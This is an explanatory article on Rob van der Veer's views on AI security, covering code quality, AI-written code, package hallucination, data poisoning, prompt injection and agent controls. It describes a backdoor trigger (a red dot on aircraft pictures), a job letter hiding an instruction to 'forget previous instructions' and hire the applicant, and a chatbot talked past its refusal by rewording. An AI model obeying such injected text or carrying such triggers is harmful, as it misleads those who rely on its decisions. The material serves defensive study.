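# Rob van der Veer's talks, podcasts and writing on AI security

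## Who Rob van der Veer is and where he has set out his views

Rob van der Veer is a Dutch software and AI engineer who speaks and writes about the security of AI systems. He is Chief AI Officer at Software Improvement Group (SIG), a Dutch company that measures the quality of other organisations' software. He also founded the OWASP AI Exchange, a free online guide to attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. OWASP is a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security and runs the Global AppSec conferences.

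Since 2023 he has made much the same case in talks, podcasts and writing. He argues that organisations should build and secure AI as they would any other software, and design every system on the assumption that its model can be wrong, even if nobody has attacked it. He also wants AI security standards to be written in the open, with outside experts able to contribute. His usual audience is security people, who tend to know software better than AI. In *It's Just Software, What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (2024), an ITSPmagazine podcast previewing a conference, he said that two weeks before the event fifty people had signed up for his one-day AI security training, only three of them data scientists.

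### From data mining to software quality

Van der Veer studied computer science, specialised in AI, and started working in the field in 1992 as a programmer and data scientist. The words "artificial intelligence" frightened clients at the time, so he and his colleagues sold their work as "data mining" or "pattern recognition". He has also been a researcher, a hacker, a chief technology officer and, for about nine years, chief executive of AI companies. He described this career in an ITSPmagazine interview, *Leaning in on ISO 5338, ISO 27090/27091, and the OWASP AI Exchange*.

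Some of that early work was for the Dutch police. His team's software predicted where common crimes would happen, to help the police decide where to be present. It also tried to predict the criminal careers of individuals. He still calls the crime forecasts a triumph, but he often cites the predictions about individuals as an idea that only seemed good at the time. In *AI is just software*, his 2024 keynote at OWASP's Lisbon conference, he said of the engineering in those years, "We made a bit of a mess." Some of the projects failed because they grew too complex.

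Van der Veer joined Software Improvement Group (SIG) around 2012 and moved from writing programs to analysing other people's. He told ITSPmagazine he had made so many mistakes that he wanted to help other organisations avoid them. According to SIG's profile *Rob van der Veer*, he set up its security and privacy practice and its AI practice. He was a senior director there at the start of 2024 and a senior principal expert by that summer, and later became Chief AI Officer.

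SIG sells Sigrid, a platform that analyses software and reports on its quality. In the ITSPmagazine interview, Van der Veer described the company as now mainly a software vendor, with advisory services on top. Its clients want code that other teams can maintain, a sound architecture, security and privacy. When he urges AI teams to measure the quality of their code, or to take static analysis (automatic inspection of code without running it) and code review very seriously, he is recommending things his employer gets paid for. The numbers he uses to support this advice also come from SIG's own benchmark. The advice may well be right, and a benchmark of thousands of systems is more evidence than most conference speakers bring, but it needs support from people who do not sell such services. Other advice in the same keynote has no obvious commercial motive. He told the Lisbon audience, twice in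 a row, that for some uses the best protection is not to apply AI at all.

### Models and standards

A model is the part of an AI system that has learned patterns from examples. Van der Veer explained this in Lisbon with pictures of animals. Engineers label each picture "cat" or "dog" and feed the collection to a training program, which finds patterns in it. Another program then uses those patterns to label a new picture "cat" or "dog". The answer is a guess, and it becomes less reliable as the picture gets less like the examples. A language model learns from text in a similar way. During training it repeatedly predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. In use, the model gives each candidate word a probability, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the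 longer text. Van der Veer's example begins "Man's feline friend is". The model continues with "the cat", and a more advanced one also mentions the animal's independence and grace. He argues that to do this well for any text, a model needs some form of understanding of the world, which is why such models are so large and so expensive to train. Nothing in the procedure checks whether the continuation is true.

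A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out agreed practices or requirements, so that buyers, suppliers and auditors can work from the same text. ISO and IEC publish international standards, and CEN and CENELEC publish European ones. A security standard covers threats, which are ways someone could cause harm, and controls, which are measures that prevent, detect or limit that harm. Much published advice on AI security is guidance, which can simply list everything an organisation might do, such as adding random noise to the training data to make tampering less effective. Van der Veer said in Lisbon that a standard setting requirements must also specify when a control is necessary, how much noise is enough and which tests the system must pass. The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that spell out what companies must do to comply with the European Union's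 AI Act.

Van der Veer has worked on several of these documents. He was lead author of ISO/IEC 5338, on the life cycle of AI systems, and he contributes to ISO/IEC 27090 on AI security and ISO/IEC 27091 on AI privacy. He is elected co-editor of prEN 18282, the draft European cybersecurity standard for the AI Act, and the official liaison between OWASP and CEN/CENELEC. Within OWASP he also co-founded OpenCRE, a catalogue that links the requirements of different security standards. He started the AI Exchange under another name in 2022, according to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*. He also teaches in a programme for chief AI officers at the Abu Dhabi School of Management, according to the profile *Rob van der Veer* by SANS Institute, a security training organisation that is a partner of the Exchange.

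So when he recommends ISO/IEC 5338 or the AI Exchange, he is recommending his own work. His stake in the Exchange is more reputational than financial, since anyone may copy its material without payment or attribution. Event blurbs sometimes overstate his role. Meetup (2025), announcing his talk in Amsterdam, called him the main author of the AI Act security standard, but SIG, SANS Institute and his own slides list him as co-editor.

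### Talks and interviews since 2023

Sessionize's profile *Rob van der Veer* puts his total at more than 300 speaking engagements. Speakers supply such profiles themselves and Sessionize does not vouch for them, so the figure is his own. For the period from February 2023 to January 2024 the OWASP AI Exchange keeps a dated list of appearances, and slides, programmes and podcast pages fill in much of what came after. The main ones are these:

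- 15 February 2023: "Attacking and Protecting Artificial Intelligence", at OWASP's conference in Dublin, a structured walk through the theory of AI security.
- 23 February 2023: an interview on The Application Security Podcast about the OWASP AI Security and Privacy Guide, the forerunner of the AI Exchange, and about the mistakes that AI engineers typically make with software.
- 4 July 2023: "AI Security in 13 minutes", a SIG webinar.
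- 6 September 2023: an episode of The MLSecOps Podcast on the AI life cycle and on protecting machine learning through people, processes and technology.
- 5 January 2024: two recordings with the same date on the AI Exchange's list, one for the company Robust Intelligence on the threat landscape and one for the podcast Resilient Cyber.
- 24 January 2024: the Redefining CyberSecurity interview with Sean Martin, which ITSPmagazine published as a podcast and a video. They discussed regulation, ethics and who in an organisation should take charge of AI risk.
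- 29 January 2024: "Treat AI as software", on re:Invent Security.
- 19 February 2024: van der Veer's *(Gen)AI security & privacy controls* (2024), slides for a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, on the state of work at ISO/IEC, CEN/CENELEC and OWASP.
- June 2024: the ITSPmagazine preview of the Lisbon conference, with the AI researcher Isabel Praça and the security specialist Dinis Cruz.
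- 28 June 2024: "AI is just software – what could possibly go wrong?", the opening keynote in Lisbon that day, which he built as a series of AI "triumphs" and "disasters".
- 12 December 2024: van der Veer's *AI and OWASP* (2024), a talk for OWASP's Los Angeles chapter on AI-generated code, attacks on models and the controls against them.
- November 2025: the Amsterdam talk, on how organisations can benefit from the standards work at OWASP, ISO and CEN/CENELEC.
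- 25 June 2026: a half-hour presentation of the AI Exchange at OWASP's Vienna conference, on the programme with his co-leads Aruneesh Salhotra and Behnaz Karimi.
- 2026: a return to the podcast of February 2023. The Application Security Podcast's *AI Security* covers the coordination of standards, the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, and red teaming (testing a system by attacking it) in connection with AI agents, which are systems that take actions with tools.

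In an undated episode of Trust vs., the podcast of the security certification company HITRUST, Van der Veer discusses his AI start-ups of the 1990s, transformer models (the design behind today's language models) and the AI Act.

The evidence is stronger for some conference appearances than for others. The evidence for Amsterdam and Vienna is an announcement and a programme, which show what the organisers planned but not what happened. OWASP also lists him as a speaker at its 2024 San Francisco conference but names no session. OWASP (2025) lists him among the attendees in Barcelona in May 2025, which is not enough to conclude that he spoke.

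### Texts, recordings and signed articles

The Lisbon keynote is the fullest statement of his views. SIG published it as a handout that pairs the slides with a full transcript. OWASP's *Keynotes* lists him among the conference's keynote speakers.

Both ITSPmagazine conversations also have full transcripts, but software made them and the publisher warns of inaccuracies. They contain many errors. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, appears as "Anissa", CEN/CENELEC as "Sensenelic", and package hallucination, where a language model invents the name of a software component, as "packets hallucinations". The meaning is nearly always clear, but the exact wording is less reliable, and an odd phrase may come from the software rather than from van der Veer. Unlike the keynote, the conversations include other speakers. Martin asks why van der Veer would no longer build the police systems,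 and Cruz objects that most ordinary software is broken too.

Only the slides are available from the Los Angeles talk, not the speech. Many contain only a picture or a few words, and much of the material comes from the Lisbon keynote, including the cat, the poisoned aircraft pictures and the job application with a hidden instruction. Repeating an argument in both talks adds no evidence for it. The Los Angeles slides are more useful where they go beyond the keynote, especially in a diagram that arranges the threats to an AI system by where they occur and then adds the groups of controls.

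The Dublin talk and the podcasts have video or audio recordings, and the Dublin talk also has slides. The written descriptions of the Application Security Podcast and Trust vs. episodes are short and promotional, so they reliably show which topics he discussed but give little evidence of what he argued. This matters most for the 2026 episode, because its description lists agents as a topic without giving his position on them.

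SIG names him as the writer of its *AI readiness guide*, which offers leaders practical steps on governance, risk management, development and security, so it can be read as his own view. He also publishes short pieces on LinkedIn under his own name, and one that compared some uses of technology to smoking on aeroplanes led to the January 2024 interview. His SIG profile links to an article about ISO/IEC 5338 but lists no author for it, and SIG's 2023 benchmark report, which he cites in Lisbon, is a company publication. Unsigned SIG pages are partly marketing, and they show the company's position, which he may share or may have shaped. The standards and the AI Exchange are collective works, so a sentence in them is not necessarily his, even where he led the writing.

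He also co-wrote a children's book, *Luna and the magic AI paintbrush*, for ages four to eight. He wanted it to end on the message that humans should stay in control of AI. He said in Lisbon that he was struggling with the moral and gave the whole story to ChatGPT, which came up with the idea that the magic is in Luna and not in the paintbrush.

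## Treating AI as software

Van der Veer's best-known argument is that organisations should bring AI into the practices they already use for software. "Act as if AI is software because AI is software," he said on The Elephant in AppSec, a podcast by the security company Escape. He counts an AI system as software even if one of its components has learned its behaviour from examples. He also argues that organisations already know how to produce software, and in Lisbon he listed what it takes, including teams, a life cycle, testing, documentation and an information security management system (the policies and checks an organisation uses to run its security). In his view, AI teams often work as if none of this applied to them. He told ITSPmagazine that AI engineering tends to happen in "a different room", where the main rule is to deliver a working model, no matter how.

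The third premise matters most, because the advice would be unnecessary if AI teams already followed the ordinary rules. In the ITSPmagazine interview he gave an example of the decisions he finds when assessing systems. A video recognition system was supposed to work on blurred images, to keep people anonymous. It did part of the task badly on those images, so the engineers switched to the originals. They meant no harm, but they had undone the anonymisation. An ordinary change procedure might have brought that decision to a privacy officer.

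The Lisbon keynote presents the argument on two slides. The first reads "Keep calm, AI is just software", because the methods are familiar. The next reads "Total panic! AI is software!", because people are not known for producing great software. The second slide is a joke, but it qualifies the first, since known methods only help those who apply them, and many organisations apply them poorly to ordinary software too. To show that AI has a problem of its own, van der Veer needed evidence that AI systems are worse than other software, so he used his employer's data.

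### What SIG measured

The figures come from Software Improvement Group's *Through the SIG Looking Glass* (2023), in which van der Veer wrote the chapter on AI with his colleague Asma Oualmakran. SIG rates maintainability, meaning how easily programmers can change a system, on a scale from 0.5 to 5.5 stars. O'Reilly's *How SIG Measures Maintainability* describes the method. Tools measure eight properties of the source code, such as the percentage of duplicated code, and SIG compares the results with a benchmark of other systems, so the rating is relative. In 2023 the benchmark covered more than 12,000 business systems, measured over 14 years.

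Seventy-three percent of the "AI/big data" systems scored below the benchmark average. Their mean rating was 2.7 stars, a statistically significant difference from the market average of about 3.0. The main causes were long and complicated blocks of code. The AI systems were on average in the bottom 5% of the industry for the length of their code blocks. Test code made up 1.5% of the code in a typical AI system, compared with 43% in the benchmark. *Averting a Major AI Crisis* (Van der Veer and Oualmakran, 2024) rounds the 1.5% up to 2%, as Van der Veer did in Lisbon.

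They trace the problem to the way data scientists work. Much of the code begins as a one-off experiment, and once the model works there is little reason to tidy it up. Without tests, tidying is also risky, because nobody would notice if it broke something. The tests data scientists do run usually measure the accuracy of the finished model. The 2023 chapter gives the example of a model that predicts drink sales from the weather and is right 80% of the time. A bug could be making the temperature always read zero, and without it the model might reach 95%, but nobody looks for the bug because 80% seems acceptable.

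SIG's comparison has some weaknesses. SIG used documentation and technologies such as R and TensorFlow to identify systems that revolve around statistical analysis or machine learning, so some of them may contain little that people would now call AI. The chapter does not give the number of AI systems. The "thousands of systems" van der Veer mentioned in Lisbon are the whole benchmark, which draws on open-source projects and SIG's customers and is not a random sample. SIG also compared the AI systems with software in general. It ranks database code joint last among ten technology groups, and according to the AI chapter, preparing data, often in the style of database code, takes an estimated 75 to 90% of the work in AI. Part of the gap may therefore come from data handling rather than AI itself. SIG measured maintainability, not security, although code that is hard to change is also hard to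 repair.

Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (2026) answers some of these objections. It compares more than 300 AI systems with ordinary systems of similar size in similar languages, and 72% of the AI systems fall below 3.5 stars, the level SIG recommends. But 86% of all code in the benchmark also falls below that level. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts systems and the other counts code, but the 72% alone does not show that AI systems are worse than other systems. The 73% from 2023 and the 72% from 2026 also do not form a trend, because the threshold changed from the average to 3.5 stars and SIG now counts a system as AI if, for example, its code calls a language model.

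SIG's commercial interest goes beyond code analysis. Software Improvement Group's *Develop robust AI systems that won't become liabilities* offers clients an assessment of their practices against ISO/IEC 5338. SIG helped write that standard, and it also measures the problem, sets the recommended level and charges for the assessment. Because 86% of code falls below the recommended level, the market is large. Other evidence supports the basic diagnosis. In *Software Quality for AI*, four research groups report from experience that many AI applications come from developers without proper training in software quality, mainly because the profession is so young. Their testimony makes the direction of SIG's finding believable, but it is not measurement, so the size of the gap and the word "crisis" rest on SIG's own data.

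### The remedies

Van der Veer's first remedy is to put data scientists and software engineers in the same teams. He also wants those teams to measure code quality in short feedback loops, so that programmers hear about a problem while they still remember the code. In Lisbon he conceded that managers should not force AI teams to fix every violation, and that an early experiment can be held to a lower standard than a system in production. He admits that documenting experiments will slow data scientists down. In the ITSPmagazine interview he said the AI Exchange has about 60 security controls, too many for engineers to keep in mind, and argued that a shared technical platform should handle as many as possible.

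ISO/IEC 5338 turns the general argument into a set of processes. Van der Veer (2024), in *ISO 5338 AI systems standard*, explains that it covers the whole life of an AI system, from requirements and data through testing and deployment to monitoring and maintenance. It builds on an existing standard for the software life cycle, number 12207. Building a model does not even get a process of its own, because it fits into the existing one called Implementation. What the standard adds is a list of "particularities" for each process, the points where AI needs extra attention. For example:

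- AI engineers train models on real and often sensitive data, whereas ordinary programmers can work with anonymous test data.
- Project managers should expect the experimental stages to be hard to predict.
- A team should keep checking a model in use, because it can go "stale".

A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers management: who is responsible, which AI systems the organisation has and what effects they could have. Van der Veer advised his Lisbon audience to set this up by extending their existing risk management, application inventories and training programmes rather than starting from scratch.

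On The Elephant in AppSec he also recommended having different people prepare the data and train the model. AI development brings real data into the engineering environment, where someone can leak it or tamper with it, and a second person might notice if the first did either. According to Escape's account of the conversation, he would also separate application engineers from data scientists, which seems to conflict with his advice to mix them. The two are compatible if separation applies to access rights and duties while mixing applies to daily collaboration, though a team of three would struggle to do both.

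He ended the keynote with the question of who should do all this work. His "AI wayfinder" is a diagram that arranges the vocabulary of responsible AI, such as bias, explainability and robustness, around a picture of an AI system, and marks each term as a matter of security, privacy or both. On the slides that follow, van der Veer removed everything outside security and divided up what was left:

- AI engineers take care of the mathematical defences against manipulated inputs and poisoned training data.
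- Security staff extend their usual controls to new assets such as training data, and make sure that the suppliers of data, models and hosting do their part.
- The organisation as a whole limits the harm a wrong model can do, through human oversight and automated checks.
- Management, meaning the technology chief and the people in charge of risk and compliance, keeps an inventory of AI systems, assigns responsibilities and assesses impact.

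Van der Veer told security staff not to try to master the data science unless they were strong in mathematics. He said most would do better to make sure that the AI engineers had the right security skills.

### What "just" leaves out

The word "just" doesn't fit this division of work well. Van der Veer told ITSPmagazine that half of the controls against attacks on machine learning belong to data science. He also said in Lisbon that when an attacker has poisoned a model by tampering with its training data, there is "no code to review". *The AIQ Meta-Testbed* (2020) makes the broader point that methods for checking source code cannot reach the logic inside trained models.

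The keynote includes a case with no attacker. Engineers trained a model to tell huskies from wolves, and it did so perfectly. When they checked which parts of the pictures the model used, they found that it relied on the background, because all the wolves stood in snow. The code around such a model could be short, readable and thoroughly tested, and SIG's benchmark would give it a good rating, because the mistake was in what the model had learned.

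Software Improvement Group's own publications qualify the slogan. The group's *Is AI software?* (2025) quotes the definition in ISO/IEC 5338, "software systems with unique characteristics", and lists seven such characteristics. One is that AI learns rules from examples, so errors are part of the process.

The argument therefore works better as advice about organisation than as a description of the technology. An AI system needs an owner, version control, tests and supplier checks like any other system, and a company that already has these should not build a separate set for AI. Van der Veer accepts that existing security skills may not be enough and that clean code does not guarantee a reliable model. His rule of zero trust toward models, which tells designers to assume that the model can be wrong, addresses errors that code review cannot catch.

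### When AI writes the code

Code written by AI should be an easier case because it is ordinary code that people can read, test and analyse, even though the model remains opaque. Van der Veer uses two stories to show that familiar methods can still fail.

In the first, a programmer asks ChatGPT for code that connects a Node.js application to the ArangoDB database. The answer uses a package (a ready-made software component) named "arangodb", which doesn't exist. The real package is "arangojs". Normally the programmer would get an error and look for the right name. But an attacker who knows that ChatGPT tends to invent this name can publish a malicious package under it. If that package also connects to the database properly, the programmer may not notice anything wrong.

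The example comes from *Can you trust ChatGPT's package recommendations?* by the security researcher Bar Lanyado (2023). He asked ChatGPT 201 questions about Node.js, and more than 40 of the answers included at least one unpublished package. As a demonstration, he then published a harmless package named "arangodb" and had a simulated victim install it on ChatGPT's advice.

Van der Veer also told the Lisbon audience that Lanyado had got 300,000 downloads for an invented package. But in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado reported "more than 30k authentic downloads" in three months for an empty package called "huggingface-cli". He had uploaded a second package with a nonsense name to estimate how many downloads came from automated scanners. His count was still rising in March 2024, three months before the keynote, but the 300,000 figure more likely contains an extra zero.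 *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* gives a lower count, more than 15,000, and notes that it is unclear whether AI-generated code caused the downloads. A person could also easily guess the name, since the real tool is called huggingface-cli too and only its installation command differs. Lanyado did find the wrong command in the installation instructions of a repository for research by Alibaba.

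The threat remains in models newer than those of 2024. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five leading models and found that 3.63 to 5.02% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In the 2024 study it used for comparison, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. All five newer models invented 104 of the same names, which gives attackers a ready list of names to use. Checking that a package exists is no longer enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names that small, locally run models invent already exist in the main Python package index, as low-quality packages that occupy the name or resemble a real package.

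Van der Veer's second story is about a start-up he does not name. Its team was in a hurry to launch and used ChatGPT to translate code from one programming language to another. The new code should have generated a new ID for each user, but it set a fixed default value instead. The first customer on a server could subscribe, and the next one got the same ID and an error message. The company had 40 servers, each with its own database and default ID, so a tester had to create many accounts before two clashed. The team launched and went to bed, and by morning thousands of people had given up trying to subscribe. The company estimated the damage at 10,000 dollars or more and needed five days to find the bug.

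This team reviewed and tested the code, but the reviewers only glanced at it, and it looked logical. Van der Veer argues that a programmer typing a fixed default ID would have felt that something was wrong, the way a basketball player notices a second dribble, but no programmer typed this code. He adds that AI's mistakes are harder to catch because they differ from people's. This is one anecdote, but it makes his case for existing practice more demanding, because a review step is not enough if the reviewers are tired or rushed.

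### Review and loss of skill

In Lisbon, Van der Veer called AI-assisted programming potentially "fantastic" and said that his clients' developers were happy and seemed more productive. But he worried that maintainability and security suffer first, because problems with them do not show immediately. He recommended static analysis and careful human review, and predicted that review would become the bottleneck as programmers turned into reviewers.

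That prediction has held up well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to use AI to double their output, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). The company came close to that target in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and human reviewers were increasingly approving changes without comment. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across organisations, with tired reviewers and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help with reviewing did not find it easier to keep up. Some companies have chosen to give up human review. StrongDM, for example, instructs its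 AI agents that humans must not review the code.

In public AI research projects, the decline is more uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the work of 224 organisations on GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

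It is harder to say whether less review has led to worse software. The study by He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later reversed, nor in fixes after merging. This counts against the more alarming version of van der Veer's warning, but not against his claim that problems come later, since a design that is hard to maintain can go unnoticed for years. Software Improvement Group reports that AI-generated code had twice as many security violations as human code, but the experiment covered only 16 projects. The company also found AI-written code less maintainable in Java systems, especially large ones. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment by other researchers in which code written with AI was no harder for new developers to maintain.

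The remedy also has problems. *Insecure by design?*, a January 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, including Lanyado, points out that AI can produce a known weakness in an unfamiliar form, which static analysis tools may miss. It also cites interviews in which developers were confident they could catch security flaws in AI output but performed worse than they expected.

Van der Veer's last warning was that people need to know how to code to review code, and that they lose that knowledge if AI does all the writing. He compared reviewers to the drivers of self-driving cars, who get tired of watching, assume that things will go well and eventually forget how to drive. Without countermeasures, he said, today's senior engineers would be "the last of their kind". He advised keeping engineers programming and to "let the AI do less than it actually can". In slides from December 2024,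 he added that the skill of reviewing other people's code was already rare in teams.

The evidence that reviewers get tired is much stronger than the evidence that they lose their skills. He and colleagues cite research suggesting that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to evaluate and debug code, but they did not measure skills themselves. Glas and colleagues cite surveys in which many beginners reported lasting improvements from working with AI assistants, but these are self-assessments, and some of the research comes from GitHub, which sells such an assistant. Both could be true if beginners learn faster while experienced programmers get out of practice.

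Companies have moved in the opposite direction from van der Veer's advice. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%. A team that followed his advice would have to give up part of a measured gain in output to prevent a loss of skill for which evidence is still limited.

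## Attacks on AI models and limiting the damage

Van der Veer opened his Lisbon keynote by saying that AI is glorious, but that "without us security people, AI will also be mankind's doom", and he added that he meant it. He set aside the question of whether an AI system might become dangerous by itself, which he said people can argue about, and called the hacking of AI to do harm a threat "for sure". He concluded that the security people in the room had a job to do.

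He never described how hacked AI would bring about mankind's doom. The nearest thing in the keynote is a missile that an attacker tricks into hitting a passenger plane. When he presented that example at a military AI conference in The Hague the year before, people told him they did not want to give AI autonomy. Someone asked what would happen if the enemy did, and nobody had an answer. The worst real harm in the keynote, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, involved no attacker. A fraud-detection system used dual nationality as a sign of fraud, and officials treated the people it flagged unacceptably. The scandal led the cabinet to resign in 2021. In the keynote, he therefore makes a good case that attackers could do serious harm through AI, but a weaker one that hacking is the most likely route to catastrophe.

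### Three places of attack

In his December 2024 slides, van der Veer sorted the threats to an AI system into "three attack surfaces", according to where the attacker gets in:

- Development. Attackers tamper with the training data or the model before anyone uses it, or steal them. In a data poisoning attack, for example, they add false examples to the training data so that the model learns the wrong thing.
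- Use of the model. Attackers send the model input, as any user can. His slides show an evasion attack in which a model takes a stop sign for a speed limit of 35.
- The running system. Attackers break into the software and servers around the model by ordinary hacking. They might guess a password and copy the model.

Attackers can cause the same harm by different routes. A competitor can copy a model by taking it from the developers' files, breaking into the live system, or asking the model many questions and training a new one on the answers. In the late-2023 text of the AI Exchange, OWASP explained that it sorted threats by where they arise because each route needs different controls. Strong passwords, for example, help against a break-in but don't stop a paying customer from using the model's answers to train a copy.

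### The aircraft with a red dot

In van der Veer's main example of poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data and exploits the result once the model is in use. A model in a missile is trained on labelled pictures to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones, so that the missile never hits a commercial plane. The attacker gets into the collection and adds a few pictures of friendly aircraft with a red dot on the front, labelled "enemy". During training, the model learns to treat the dot as a sign of an enemy. The attacker can then make a passenger plane a target by shining a laser dot on it.

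The dot makes the attack hard to catch. In an earlier version of the example, from OWASP's late-2023 text, an attacker labels pictures of houses as fighter planes. A good set of test pictures may reveal this, because the model would classify ordinary houses as planes. But if the attacker mislabels only houses with a white cross on the door, the model will behave normally on other pictures and pass the tests, since nobody thought to include such houses.

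"You can't detect this," van der Veer told the Lisbon audience. He said engineers can look for odd pictures in the training data, but real pictures vary so much that a dot may not stand out (airlines paint logos on their planes, for example). They can also add noise, which reduces accuracy, or use a smaller model, which has less room to store such details, but none of these measures fully solves the problem. Poisoned data or a poisoned model can also come from an outside supplier, and open-source components in the training environment often have access to the data. He therefore considered the remaining risk high and said, "You almost need to assume that the data has been poisoned."

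"Can't detect" is too strong, since Van der Veer admitted that searching the data sometimes works, but the more careful conclusion is reasonable. The 2026 version of OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* describes another defence, distorting images slightly so that a trigger no longer works. Light compression can remove a trigger made of fine noise. A visible patch, such as a red dot, requires stronger and more varied distortion, which can also reduce accuracy on normal pictures. Van der Veer had already pointed out that this loss isn't always acceptable in a weapon. However, he argued from how testing works rather than from measurements, and he cited no case of someone poisoning a system in use this way, so the example doesn't show how often attackers succeed.

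An attacker may not need to break into any system to poison a language model. Van der Veer said that anyone can put false material on the internet, and a model trained on it will pick it up. Many agents also keep a memory between tasks. OWASP AI Exchange now links this memory to data poisoning, because text an attacker inserts into it can influence the agent's later work.

### The job letter

In the other example, a company asks a language model to read application letters and recommend whom to hire. One applicant, the fictional Jacob Turner, writes an ordinary letter and adds a line at the bottom telling the model to forget its previous instructions and hire him. In the AI Exchange's version, the line is in white text on a white background, so a human reader would never see it. The company's software pastes the letter into the same prompt as its own instructions, so the model may obey the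 applicant. Van der Veer compared this attack, called indirect prompt injection, to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer.

He called the problem "impossible to solve", because natural language is not as strict as most computer languages and a model can have difficulty distinguishing instructions from other text. Programmers dealt with a similar weakness in databases by sending commands and data separately. OWASP AI Exchange notes that language models have no equivalent, because everything reaches the model as one text. Van der Veer said that marking the letter as untrusted helps to some extent, but that the best solution is to leave AI out of some uses. He also had ethical doubts about using AI to judge applicants, because such software can easily become unfair.

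Later evidence also indicates that the problem is unsolved. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) states that there are "zero agentic AI systems" that are secure against these attacks. In *The Prompt Injection Problem*, the newsletter writer manveerc cites the system card (the safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026. When the model was operating a computer with every safeguard on, automated attacks took control of it on the first attempt 8% of the time, rising to 50% with unlimited attempts. In coding environments, the figure was 0%.

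Even 8% is a lot for a system that reads letters from strangers. The 0% is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks the testers tried, and real attackers adapt. These figures don't prove that the problem is impossible to solve, and van der Veer's reason for thinking so is incomplete. A human recruiter reads the same imprecise language and would be unlikely to mistake Jacob's last line for an order from the boss. Much of the problem must therefore come from how current models handle text.

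The AI Exchange now makes the narrower claim that, under current architectures, prompt injection is "not solvable at the model layer alone", which leaves room for solutions in the system around the model. One design it lists, CaMeL, turns the user's request into program steps that run in isolation, and attaches rules to each piece of data about where it may go. This could keep a malicious letter from making the system send e-mails, but the letter could still sway the model's assessment of Jacob, which is the harm in the hiring example. For such uses, van der Veer's advice to leave AI out, or at least to have a person read the letters, still makes sense.

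### Zero trust toward models

Van der Veer's general answer to these threats is a "zero trust approach to models". In network security, zero trust means that a device doesn't get access just because it is inside the company's network. For models, it means designing the system assuming the model can make wrong decisions, "with or without being attacked". The classifier that took snow for a sign of a wolf went wrong without an attacker, while the one in the missile needed one, but designers can limit the harm in both cases without knowing the cause.

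He wants organisations to give a model as little sensitive data as possible, since it can't leak data it never received. He also wants them to limit what its decisions can affect, through human oversight, automated checks or fewer permissions. He suggested not letting AI control the missile.

OWASP AI Exchange, of which van der Veer is lead editor, has worked this out in detail for prompt injection. It describes seven layers of protection, none of them sufficient by itself. Two try to stop the attack: training and instructing the model to resist manipulation, and filtering what goes in and comes out. The other five assume that an attack will get through anyway:

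- A person approves certain critical actions. This works only in moderation, because people soon tire of approving things that are nearly always harmless.
- Software watches for suspicious behaviour, such as an e-mail summariser trying to send a thousand e-mails. It can only react once the behaviour has started.
- The agent gets the same rights as the user it works for. Users often have far more rights than the agent needs.
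- The agent gets only the rights its task requires, so a summariser can read e-mail but not send it. Designers do not always know the task in advance.
- The agent gets rights only at the moment it needs them, and the system can tighten them as soon as untrusted text comes in.

Human approval looks like the weakest of these by van der Veer's reasoning, because his warning about tired code reviewers applies just as well to someone approving an agent's hundredth request. Restricting permissions is more dependable, but it makes the agent less useful. Manveerc accepts that tradeoff and argues that agents which need human review for irreversible actions will assist people rather than replace them.

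### From classifiers to agents

Van der Veer's examples have changed more than his advice. The husky and wolf slide comes from his Dublin talk in February 2023, and most of the examples in OWASP's late-2023 text also involve classifiers, which label their input. That text covers prompt injection near the end, under application security, and describes generative AI as "not that different from other forms of AI" for a security framework. In Lisbon in 2024, van der Veer gave language models and classifiers equal place and called indirect prompt injection "a big thing". By December 2024, his slides listed prompt injection alongside evasion as an attack on a model in use.

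Guidance on agents came later. The 2025 edition of the OWASP AI Exchange has a short passage that compares them to voice assistants that can control the heating, send e-mails and invite more assistants into the conversation. It advises against giving generative AI direct control over access. By 2026 the AI Exchange had a long overview of agents and related guidance in other chapters. Chris Cochran leads the work on agents, so the details may not be van der Veer's own.

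The overview's approach is still recognisably van der Veer's. It treats agents as an extension of existing AI systems and "not a separate threat landscape", and mostly emphasises limiting the damage. It also adopts the "lethal trifecta" described by the programmer Simon Willison. An agent can leak sensitive data if it has access to the data, reads text that an attacker controls and can send information out. Removing any one of these conditions stops the leak, so *Agentic AI and Security* recommends splitting up tasks so that each part lacks at least one. This is difficult because, as manveerc points out, almost every use people want needs all three.

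In 2024 van der Veer was much less worried about direct prompt injection, where the user manipulates the model, but that judgment needs revising for agents. His example was a chatbot that refused to explain how to hack somebody's wifi, but answered when the user asked how others could attack his own. He left most of the defence to the vendors. He said companies should think twice about a chatbot that could embarrass them or agree to a sale, but he saw little to worry about in most other uses.

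This made sense for chatbots, because the attacker usually got only an answer to his own question. With an agent, the risk depends on whose permissions it has. If it can do only what the user could do, the user gains little by manipulating it. But if it has access to every customer's records, any customer may be able to manipulate it into using that access. OWASP AI Exchange now includes unauthorised actions among the effects of direct injection, and warns that an agent may refuse a request at first but comply by the tenth turn of a conversation. His broader ranking has held up better, since the Exchange still considers indirect injection the main threat in most agentic systems.

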